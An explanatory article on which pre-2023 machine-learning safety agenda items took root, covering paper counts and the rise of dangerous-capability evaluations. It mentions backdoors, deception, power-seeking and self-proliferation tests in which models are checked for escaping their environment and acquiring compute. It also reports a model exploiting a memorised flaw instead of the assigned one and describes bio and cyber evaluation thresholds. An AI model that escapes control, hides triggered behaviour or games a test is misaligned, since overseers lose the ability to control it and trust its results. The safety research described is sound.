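# Which machine-learning safety agenda items from before ChatGPT took root after 2023

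## What did the overview papers of 2020–2022 ask machine-learning researchers to study?

Machine-learning safety is the study of how to keep machine-learning systems from doing harm, including harm from which humanity could not recover. Between 2020 and 2022, three overview papers set out technical problems for researchers who wanted to make such a catastrophe less likely. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) sorted their problems into four areas. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) described and rated twelve problems.

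Each problem that these papers proposed for others to study is an agenda item. Some items took root after 2023, meaning that people other than their proposers kept producing work on them and that developers or public institutions came to use the results. Some stalled. For others, a different method or work under another name came to serve the same purpose.

### Models, benchmarks and existential risk

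A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. It contains many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model's outputs on the examples are close to the desired ones. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that this makes ordinary software engineering a poor guide to safety. Nobody can read the model's rules from its weights, no short patch to the code will remove every error, and testers can only check the model case by case. A language model is a model that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write.

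Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a rule for scoring. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is an old and easy example. Hendrycks and Mazeika counted on benchmarks to steer the field. A good benchmark attracts people to work on a vague aim by turning it into a task with a score.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Critch and Krueger considered only extinction, arguing that people can more easily agree on what it is and that it matters. This excluded futures in which humans survive but stagnate. Hendrycks and Mazeika used the full definition.

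Unlike most others, such risks allow no second attempt, which Hendrycks and Mazeika expressed through "nines of reliability". An event that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* nines, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 90 per cent is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. For most machines, the remaining risk is acceptable beyond some number of nines, but they argued that no such number exists for a permanent catastrophe. If the catastrophe occurs at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average, so the returns to further reliability do not fall steeply.

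All three overview papers predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and much of the field's safety work at the time still used images. *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), a forum post on the same twelve problems as the 2022 paper, noted that most research on backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) used image models. It also described anomaly detection, the flagging of inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before, as more neglected for text than for images. Once ChatGPT had brought language models to the general public, agenda items developed on image classifiers risked losing much of their audience unless researchers could show that they were useful for chatbots.

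### From one person and one system to many of each

When Critch and Krueger published their overview in June 2020, they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested several reasons for this. The subject involves too many stakeholders for any one researcher to handle, and computer scientists did not usually write about the harm their inventions might do. Most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, which are easier to explain. Science fiction had also already covered the subject, which put some academics off.

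"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (ARCHES, 2020) addresses AI researchers who already have some interest in existential safety and want to know what the technical challenges might be. It does not try to show that a catastrophe is likely, and it does not rank its 29 research directions. For each direction, it gives a motivating scenario, some existing work to build on, and an account of how the results might do harm if deployed carelessly. It notes that leaving out every direction with possible bad side effects would have produced a very empty document.

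Their central concept is prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. A system could be prepotent without human-level or general intelligence. It might become so by outdoing the world's scientists and engineers, by persuading governments to give up control of their resources, or by copying itself too fast for anyone to respond, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent host.

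Critch and Krueger argued that a prepotent system would probably make the planet unsurvivable for humans unless people took pains to make it safe. Humans survive only within a narrow range of temperature, air pressure, water and food, and most large changes to the planet would push conditions outside that range. An arbitrarily chosen planet would probably be unsurvivable for the same reason. The argument relies heavily on this comparison, which is open to question because engineers do not pick their systems at random. Critch and Krueger conceded that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they did not claim to know how much would suffice.

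Critch and Krueger treated people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and they grouped the directions by the number of humans and the number of systems involved, naming the humans first. Twelve of the directions concern a single human with a single system ("single/single"), including transparency, preference learning and methods for shutting a system down safely. Eight concern one human with many systems, five concern many humans who share one system, and four concern many humans with many systems. An institution counts as one human if it is united enough to act like one. Within each group, directions on comprehending the system come first, followed by those on instructing it and then those on regaining control when comprehension and instruction fail.

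This sequence reflects the view that progress on the simple case, with one person and one system, helps with cases involving more of either. It does not rank the directions by importance. Critch and Krueger insisted that the simple case would not last. Once one person can delegate to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in it, its makers may disagree about how to use it, and both they and their rivals will have commercial reasons to copy it. Critch and Krueger left open whether governments and firms could manage the result without new technical tools, but recommended preparing in any case. They cited the treaty that banned ozone-destroying chemicals as a reason for hope. Their example of what could go wrong was the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010, which competing trading algorithms helped to cause.

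### A list for researchers who did not worry about extinction

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared the following year, written by researchers from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI for a different reader. Hendrycks, commenting on the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter*, said he wanted more than a third of the machine-learning research community to work on safety. He thought this required thousands of researchers, more than the small circle of people motivated by existential risk could supply. He meant to attract the rest with interesting problems and prestige for solving them, and did not expect philosophical arguments to win them over.

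The paper avoided the phrase "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which Hendrycks called a nonstarter for most academics. It left existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or referred to "permanent catastrophe". Woodside and Hendrycks explained in a 2022 forum post that the paper addressed academics, and that much of that audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk".

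"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues for safety research on grounds that an engineer who never thinks about human extinction could accept. It says the work should start early, because by one estimate for the US Department of Defense, about 75 per cent of the decisions that settle a system's safety come early in its development. The Internet's designers did not plan for security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. The paper also warns that competition can lead companies to neglect safety. Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators tend to act only after a disaster, and they can act better if researchers already have solutions to offer.

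Hendrycks and colleagues divided the work into four areas:

- **Robustness** means withstanding hazards, whether rare events or deliberate attacks.
- **Monitoring** means identifying hazards, for example by detecting misuse or finding functions in a model that nobody knew were there.
- **Alignment** means giving systems objectives that represent human values and having them pursue those objectives safely.
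- **Systemic safety** means using machine learning to reduce dangers in the surroundings of AI systems, through better cyber defence and better-informed decisions by political leaders.

The plain-language summary *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) illustrates what could go wrong in the first three. A self-driving car meets an ambulance in front of a green light, or birds on the road. A face-recognition system guarding a building works perfectly, except that it admits anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses. A game-playing agent, set to score points in a boat race, finds that it can score well by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The last case is an example of proxy gaming, in which a system does well on a stand-in measure but doesn't do what people wanted.

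An appendix to the paper illustrates this strategy by listing twelve problems and marking which kinds of risk each would directly reduce: risks to a single system in the near term, to an organisation operating one, to society, or risks from future systems. All twelve are marked for future systems and for at least one kind of near-term risk, so a researcher could take up any of them for near-term reasons alone. The drawback is that somebody could spend years on, say, adversarial robustness (correct behaviour on inputs that an attacker has designed to cause failure) without ever encountering the paper's long-term reason for including it, which was that a powerful system told to maximise a learned measure of human values would search for the measure's errors just as an attacker would.

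Hendrycks acknowledged that the list was unsettled. Some well-informed colleagues had told his team that certain alignment problems were unimportant, while others had called the same problems the most critical, so the team included most directions. He added that he had needed about a year to get his bearings after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and that writing such a document soon after a paradigm shift might be too hasty. ChatGPT was released a little over a year after the paper.

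### Twelve problems and their ratings

By June 2022 Hendrycks was ready to put existential risk in a title. With Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois he wrote a guide to analysing how a piece of research bears on it, and they borrowed their tools from the engineering of dangerous plants and machines. Their starting point is a formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. In a chemical plant, safer chemicals reduce the hazard, a site far from any town reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika matched the four areas of 2021 to these factors. Robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard within the model. Systemic safety acts on all three factors from outside the model.

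Hendrycks and Mazeika named eight speculative hazards: weaponisation, people growing enfeebled by handing over too much to machines, the erosion of shared knowledge, badly specified objectives, the lock-in of one group's values, unexpected new functions in models, deception, and power-seeking. They listed research problems in an appendix and asked researchers to report the "capabilities externality" of their work, meaning any gain in general capability that comes as a side effect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* is mainly an argument about how training could produce systems with harmful goals, rather than a list of problems for researchers to take up.

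Woodside and Hendrycks's twelve items differ slightly from the twelve of 2021. Transparency, the overview papers' word for interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings), became a separate item; the 2021 paper had deliberately avoided a broad call for it and asked for narrower things. Power aversion and cooperative AI, which had received only passing mentions in 2021, also became items. Proxy gaming was no longer a separate item because, Woodside and Hendrycks explained, it looked for the time being like several other problems applied to agents that make long sequences of decisions.

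Each problem received one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much risk substantial progress would remove, and it is higher for problems that affect many of the ways an existential catastrophe could happen. Neglectedness is how underexplored a problem is relative to others. A high score counts in a problem's favour because an additional researcher makes a bigger difference in a less crowded field. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected more neglect where a problem concerns the far future or values that markets ignore, lies outside most researchers' skills, or does not seem respectable. Tractability is how much progress additional resources would probably bring, and they thought progress was more likely where benchmarks exist and researchers are already improving their scores on them.

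| Area | Problem | What it covers | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | Withstanding inputs designed to cause failure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | Flagging novel hazards for human review | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Interpretable uncertainty | Confidence estimates that people can read and trust | 2 | 1 | 2 |
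| Monitoring | Transparency | Understanding a model's inner workings | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring | Trojans (backdoors) | Finding hidden behaviour with a secret trigger | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Honest AI | Models that output only what they hold to be true | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Power aversion | Models that avoid gaining more power than necessary | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Moral decision-making | Models that understand ethics and act on it | 3 | 3 | 2 |
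| Alignment | Value clarification | Systems that do research in moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | ML for cyberdefence | Detecting intrusions and malicious programs | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | ML for improving epistemics | Forecasting and advice for political leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Systemic safety | Cooperative AI | Reducing failures of cooperation among AIs and humans | 3 | 3 | 1 |

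Nine of the twelve problems have the maximum rating for importance, so the problems differ mainly in the other two columns. Transparency has the lowest mark in both, which made it the least promising of those nine for an extra researcher. Cyberdefence is the only problem with three dots for tractability. Woodside and Hendrycks explained that it applies existing machine learning and does not necessarily need new fundamental research.

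Hendrycks and Mazeika called the table a rough sketch and expected its values to change. The forum post supports each rating with a line or two, and the evidence is mostly an informal head count. Anomaly detection got two dots for neglectedness because its most cited paper had somewhat over 1,000 citations, while adversarial robustness had a paper with more than 10,000. According to the post, "just a handful of people" worked on power aversion and nobody worked on value clarification. The raters also gave some of their highest neglectedness scores to problems they said they were working on themselves, such as limits on a model's power and benchmarks for geopolitical forecasting. This need not mean bias, since people who think a problem is neglected have good reason to start working on it, but the ratings are still the opinion of one small group.

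The three papers are also not independent evidence, because Hendrycks was first author of two of them, and he and Critch had already written a paper together on teaching human values to models. The overlap between their lists shows what a few connected people believed in those years, but it is weaker evidence of what the wider field thought.

The table omits one item that later became prominent, the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues asked for such tests under the heading "emergent hazardous capabilities". They worried that large models acquire abilities that their makers neither plan nor notice. GPT-3 had learned some arithmetic as it grew, though nobody had set out to teach it any, and users of another model found after its release that its pictures improved markedly if they added "generated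 by Unreal Engine" to the request. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted large research groups to begin scanning models for capabilities that nobody had yet observed. They proposed a testbed that would keep evolving, with checks for abilities such as running malicious code. Critch and Krueger had raised a related fear a year earlier. One of the routes to extinction they described begins with developers who deploy a system without recognising how powerful it is.

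The 2021 appendix listed capability testing and backdoors in the same row, under "hidden model functionality". In 2022, only backdoors kept a row. Unexpected new functions were still among the eight hazards, but Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed finding them through anomaly detection and transparency. They did not rate the more direct method of testing a model for the dangerous ability.

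## How much research did each item receive after 2023?

The 2022 ratings were guesses about where an extra researcher would do the most good. Several groups have since counted papers, which shows roughly what researchers worked on.

The easiest way to check whether an item took root is to see whether people other than its proposers kept publishing papers on it. Dedicated institutions are better evidence of lasting funding. Practical use, such as a developer running a test before releasing a model, shows that the results affect decisions.

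An item can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Researchers can publish a great deal that nobody uses. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database of close to 4,000 papers and concludes that most were not substantive, because academics gain more from novel, citable papers than from lowering the odds of a catastrophe. Developers can also adopt a method so thoroughly that papers on it stop counting as safety research, as happened with much of the work on preference training (training a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better). And some institutions mostly write reports, which rarely appear in conference proceedings.

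Staff numbers are a rough measure of institutional research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted 620 full-time technical staff at AI safety organisations in 2025, while an earlier growth model had predicted 484. It also records that the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, closed in 2024. A closure is weak evidence that research on an agenda item has ended, because other people can continue the work.

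### Papers at three conferences

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are three of the main machine-learning conferences, and they accept 20 to 30 per cent of submissions. A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety (misaligned or frontier systems); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and rated how central safety was to the paper, using a seven-point scale.

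| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew about 21-fold between 2022 and 2026, partly because machine learning as a whole grew. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers at the three conferences in the table and two others, and found that growth accelerated from 2022, until a single year's increase exceeded the entire output of 2017. At the three conferences alone, the total number of papers grew 2.4-fold over the same period as the safety papers, so safety's share rose nearly ninefold.

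The 2026 row excludes NeurIPS, which is scheduled for 6 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. Those accepted papers equal about 43 per cent of the table's 2025 total. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers in 2026 and 8.3 per cent of them concern safety, it will add about 440 safety papers.

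A model that reads only titles and abstracts will make mistakes, and the border between safety and neighbouring classes is fuzzy. But a separate study found a safety share for 2025 within half a percentage point of the one here. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examined whether safety research addresses racial harm, used a wider set of venues, including three devoted to AI ethics. It found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

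The subdomain totals, which cover all years together, are very uneven.

| Subdomain | Papers | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings |
| Alignment training | 457 | Training models to behave as people intend |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Correct behaviour on inputs designed to cause failure |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses |
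| Safeguards | 199 | Filters, refusals and other barriers to misuse |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervising work that people cannot easily check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Testing whether a model could cause severe harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watching a model's behaviour while it runs |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Risks from several systems interacting |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Models that mislead people or pursue hidden goals |
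| Agent foundations | 27 | Mathematical theory of idealised agents |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Rules and institutions for AI |
| Control | 9 | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | Predicting AI development and planning for it |
| Model organisms | 5 | Models given a flaw on purpose, for study |
| Biorisk | 3 | Biological weapons and accidents |
| AI welfare | 2 | The interests of AI systems themselves |

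The totals start in 2019 but mostly describe the period after 2023, since 2,113 of the 2,328 safety papers date from 2024 or later. Even if all 215 older papers were about interpretability, at least 442 interpretability papers would remain for 2024 to 2026. That is more than enough to show sustained output, and the few people who proposed the agenda item cannot have written more than a small part of it.

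Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. Only 105 safety papers appeared from 2020 to 2022, so most of the 298 robustness papers must be from 2023 or later. Red-teaming is a separate category, but much of it consists of searching for inputs that make a language model misbehave, which an earlier researcher might have called an adversarial attack. Robustness and red-teaming together have 584 papers, which is a quarter of all safety papers and nearly as many as interpretability has.

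Dangerous-capability evaluations grew from almost no papers to 55, about one for every twelve on interpretability. Multi-agent safety has 45. The similar totals don't show that the two items received similar amounts of research, because evaluators often publish their results in reports that accompany a model and never submit them to a conference. For multi-agent safety, the overview papers mostly called for technical research of the kind conferences publish, so a low count is stronger evidence that little research was done.

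The classification also does not score how much a paper bears on existential risk. Its makers considered adding such a score but decided that language models judge this poorly. The table therefore includes some papers on narrow problems that are only loosely connected to the catastrophes the overview papers discuss.

### Keyword counts of preprints

Many safety papers never reach a conference, but researchers usually post their work on arXiv, an online archive that does not require peer review. A second dataset from 2026 counts arXiv papers by keyword. For each of 23 research directions, its compiler searched titles and abstracts in chosen subject categories for a set of synonyms and sorted the results by year of submission. A single combined search for safety phrases gives a total for the whole field, counting each paper once.

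| Year | Whole safety corpus | Interpretability | Interpretability per 100 papers in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 19.7 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 19.0 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 14.0 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 11.7 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 17.2 |

These figures show why growth and growth in share need separate treatment. Interpretability papers went from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025:

657 ÷ 69 ≈ 9.5

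Over the same four years the whole corpus grew slightly faster:

3,813 ÷ 351 ≈ 10.9

So interpretability research grew enormously, but slightly less than safety research as a whole. Measured from 2023, the comparison reverses, with interpretability growing 5.3 times and the corpus 4.3 times. Most of that difference comes from 2025, when interpretability papers more than doubled. The rise in output is the relevant measure of whether interpretability took root. Its share of the corpus bears on whether researchers chose it over other safety work, but that answer changes with the starting year.

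The last column is a ratio between the results of two searches. Because some interpretability papers may contain none of the general safety phrases, the ratio is best read as a comparison of rates.

By coincidence, the conference table also has 657 interpretability papers, but those were accepted at three conferences over about eight years, while the 657 here are arXiv papers from 2025 alone.

Keyword counts are noisy, and the errors differ by topic. The first search for interpretability included the word "interpretability" on its own, which matched papers from all over machine learning; removing it cut the count severalfold. The search for truthfulness returned mostly ordinary work on factual errors in language models, and the compiler excluded it from the field's total. Topics overlap, so adding their counts would count some papers more than once. New names for old work also distort the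 trend. Agent foundations barely appears in the counts before 2024, although people had worked on it for years.

Different methods can give very different paper counts for what sounds like the same topic. The keyword search found 1,777 papers on preference training and related methods in 2025. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) grouped papers from its own collection by meaning and reported only that "preference alignment" had passed 200 papers a year. Trends within one dataset are more reliable than comparisons between two.

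### A much broader definition

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts far more safety research than the conference classification does. The newest figures in its online almanac, on the *AI safety* page, cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 of them, or 21 per cent, which implies a total of roughly 56,000. The conference classification has 585 safety papers for the same six years, about one for every hundred in ETO's count.

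Some of the gap exists because ETO covers far more journals and conferences. The rest comes from what it counts as safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines this as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. The definition includes explainability, unwanted bias, user training and errors caused by noisy data. A paper on whether a vision system can cope with blurred photographs would qualify. To apply the definition, staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) labelled a sample of articles by hand. They then wrote simple labelling rules, kept those that were right at least 74 per cent of the time when they marked an article as safety research, and trained a classifier on the labels these rules produced. ETO calls the results estimates. CSET had described AI safety as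 "a fuzzy catch-all" in an earlier study of robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

Safety's share of AI research has not clearly grown under this broad definition. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Annual output roughly quadrupled over each period, but safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research in both. This is consistent with the conference figures, because both periods end before 2024, when safety's share at the three conferences jumped from 1.5 to 4.2 per cent, and because the broad definition includes many older topics that ChatGPT gave researchers no reason to study more.

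ETO also counts articles on adversarial machine learning, a field that includes one agenda item but is broader than it. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* page reports that authors in China published 8,984 articles between 2019 and 2024, with annual output growing by 105 per cent, while American authors published 6,064, with annual output falling by 9 per cent. China's share of 27 per cent implies about 33,000 articles worldwide. Research on large language models grew by 886 per cent over the same period, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Adversarial machine learning was already a big field in 2019 and remained one, but it grew more slowly than research on language models. The count doesn't show how many of the articles concern the attacks on powerful systems that worried Hendrycks and colleagues.

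Broad labels can be even more misleading for multi-agent work. ETO's new "autonomy" category, which includes multi-agent systems, grew by 165 per cent to roughly 23,000 articles. But it also includes self-driving technology, and Bosch, BMW and Honda are among the companies that published the most articles in it. Very little of this research can be about catastrophes that arise when many AI systems and stakeholders interact.

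### Items without a category

The conference classification has no subdomain for machine ethics (called "moral decision-making" in the 2022 ratings), anomaly detection or the accounting of capability side effects. Of the twelve problems that Hendrycks and Mazeika rated, only adversarial robustness and transparency have a clear counterpart in the classification, and cooperative AI partly matches multi-agent safety. Papers on the other nine had to go in other categories. A paper on anomaly detection might count as monitoring, or it might fall outside safety altogether, in the class for truthfulness and reliability. A machine ethics benchmark could go under alignment training or under ethics and fairness.

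Other classifications have the same gap. *The Guardrail*, a website that collects new safety papers every day, sorts them into ten areas, including evaluations, robustness, governance and mechanistic interpretability. None of the ten is machine ethics, anomaly detection or capability accounting, although the site also uses 52 narrower tags. The people who chose these categories evidently did not see the three items as main branches of the field. This is mild evidence that the items had failed to take root under their own names, but the categories are a poor guide to how many papers exist.

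There was certainly some research on anomaly detection. ETO's earlier survey listed "out-of-distribution detection", another name for the same problem, among the notable clusters of safety research in its data up to 2022. ETO's definition of safety research also covers systems that implement a specific conception of ethics, which would include much of machine ethics, but its total does not count these papers separately. The definition excludes using AI to detect cyber intrusions, so the safety total will mostly omit research on the cyberdefence item, however much there is.

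The data and code for the conference classification are public, so anyone could search the papers for terms such as "out-of-distribution" or "moral". The search would have to cover all 55,794 papers, because the classifier may have put relevant work outside the 2,328 it labelled as safety. It would still leave out workshops, where researchers often present early results. NeurIPS announced in August 2026 that it had accepted 102 workshops for that year's conference. The database of close to 4,000 papers is also incomplete. Its author started from about 350 known papers and looked for others that cited at least three of them. This method favours work similar to the starting list and under-represents blog posts. The database contains nothing from *Distill*, an online journal that published some of the best-known early work on interpretability.

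Even a perfect search of titles and abstracts would miss capability accounting, because researchers could do it in a single paragraph of a paper on another subject. Finding out how many did requires reading the full papers.

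## How did testing for dangerous capabilities become routine?

Few conference papers are about dangerous-capability evaluations, but by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing pages of such tests alongside their major models, and several governments had set up institutes to run their own.

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues asked for an evolving testbed and for methods of extrapolating what future models would be able to do. They suggested planting hidden functions in models to check whether detection methods could find them. Once a test had found a hazardous capability, they wanted ways to stop models from learning it or to make them forget it. Companies and institutes now routinely work on testbeds and extrapolation, and researchers plant flaws in models to check their detectors. The proposal to make models forget has fared worst, and developers mostly leave the capability in the model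 and add safeguards against its use.

### From proposal to company policy

ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, ran one early set of tests before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The team examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for signs of self-proliferation, meaning the ability to escape a local environment, earn money and pay for computers to run more AI systems. By the end of 2023 the team had become METR, an independent nonprofit that still tests models for developers.

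Two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made the general case for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They distinguished a model's ability to cause extreme harm from its inclination to do so. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or used.

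They also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals of its own. This makes capability tests useful even to a developer who cannot tell how well-behaved a model is, which Shevlane and colleagues expected to be harder to measure. They then tied the results to decisions about whether to delay or pause training, how widely to release a model, how heavily to guard it and what to tell outsiders. While the 2021 paper had mostly described what researchers should look for, this gave companies a plan for responding to dangerous capabilities once they found them.

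Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both set capability thresholds and the precautions that go with them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary, but some of the work now also serves legal purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

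The British government founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence among the areas it covers. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. The method also spread as people changed jobs. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the 2023 paper while at OpenAI, became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024.

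### One evaluation, step by step

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a full example from biology.

The evaluators start from a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. For the level OpenAI calls High, the threat model describes a novice who uses the AI model to create a biological threat already known to experts. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main things holding such a person back is a lack of laboratory skill, especially the troubleshooting and tacit knowledge that people learn in the lab and seldom write down.

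The next step is a set of tasks that stand in for the missing skill. OpenAI used four sets of questions, mostly about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. Scientists with PhDs wrote one set from protocols they had used themselves, altering any that had been published, so that a model could not have memorized the answers from the internet.

The evaluators then try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. They vary the prompts and give the model supporting software. Safety training makes this harder because the raw score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a question from one that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI therefore calculated a second score that counts refusals as correct answers.

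The threshold for three of the sets is roughly the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile, and for the tacit-knowledge set it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

| Question set | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
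| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution and kept the safeguards for that level. The evidence for that rating is weaker than three out of four suggests. Astra passed on tacit knowledge only because of the adjustment for refusals, which is worth the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions. OpenAI is also thinking of retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because the scores may now provide little new information about models. Still, wrongly treating a model as High would mean some unnecessary safeguards, while wrongly treating it as less capable could help somebody make a weapon.

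The next level, Critical, covers a model that helps an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or one that completes the whole engineering cycle without people. OpenAI tested for this with four prediction tasks based on laboratory data, and also tested versions of the model without the usual refusals. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tasks. On one, predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, the best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds are difficult to set, and it chose three of the four with the help of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The protein in the mutation task is harmless, and nobody has shown what score on that task would correspond to the ability to design a pathogen.

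### A threshold that delayed a release

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test in cyber security. A model counts as Critical in this area if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further testing showed the model met the threshold. In one exercise, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

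This is good evidence that the agenda item took root, because a test result changed what a company did, somewhat to its disadvantage. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran much of the testing and judged its own safeguards sufficient. Outsiders can check part of this. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 34.

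The same launch shows why Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a testbed that keeps evolving. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. But in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead exploited a different one from its training data. OpenAI suspected that memorisation had inflated the score, so it built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still clearly beat its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also retired two older cyber tests that had become too easy. An evolving testbed therefore exists, but as a scattered collection of tests that several organisations fix and replace. Some of it is public. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024 and later added dozens of ready-made evaluations.

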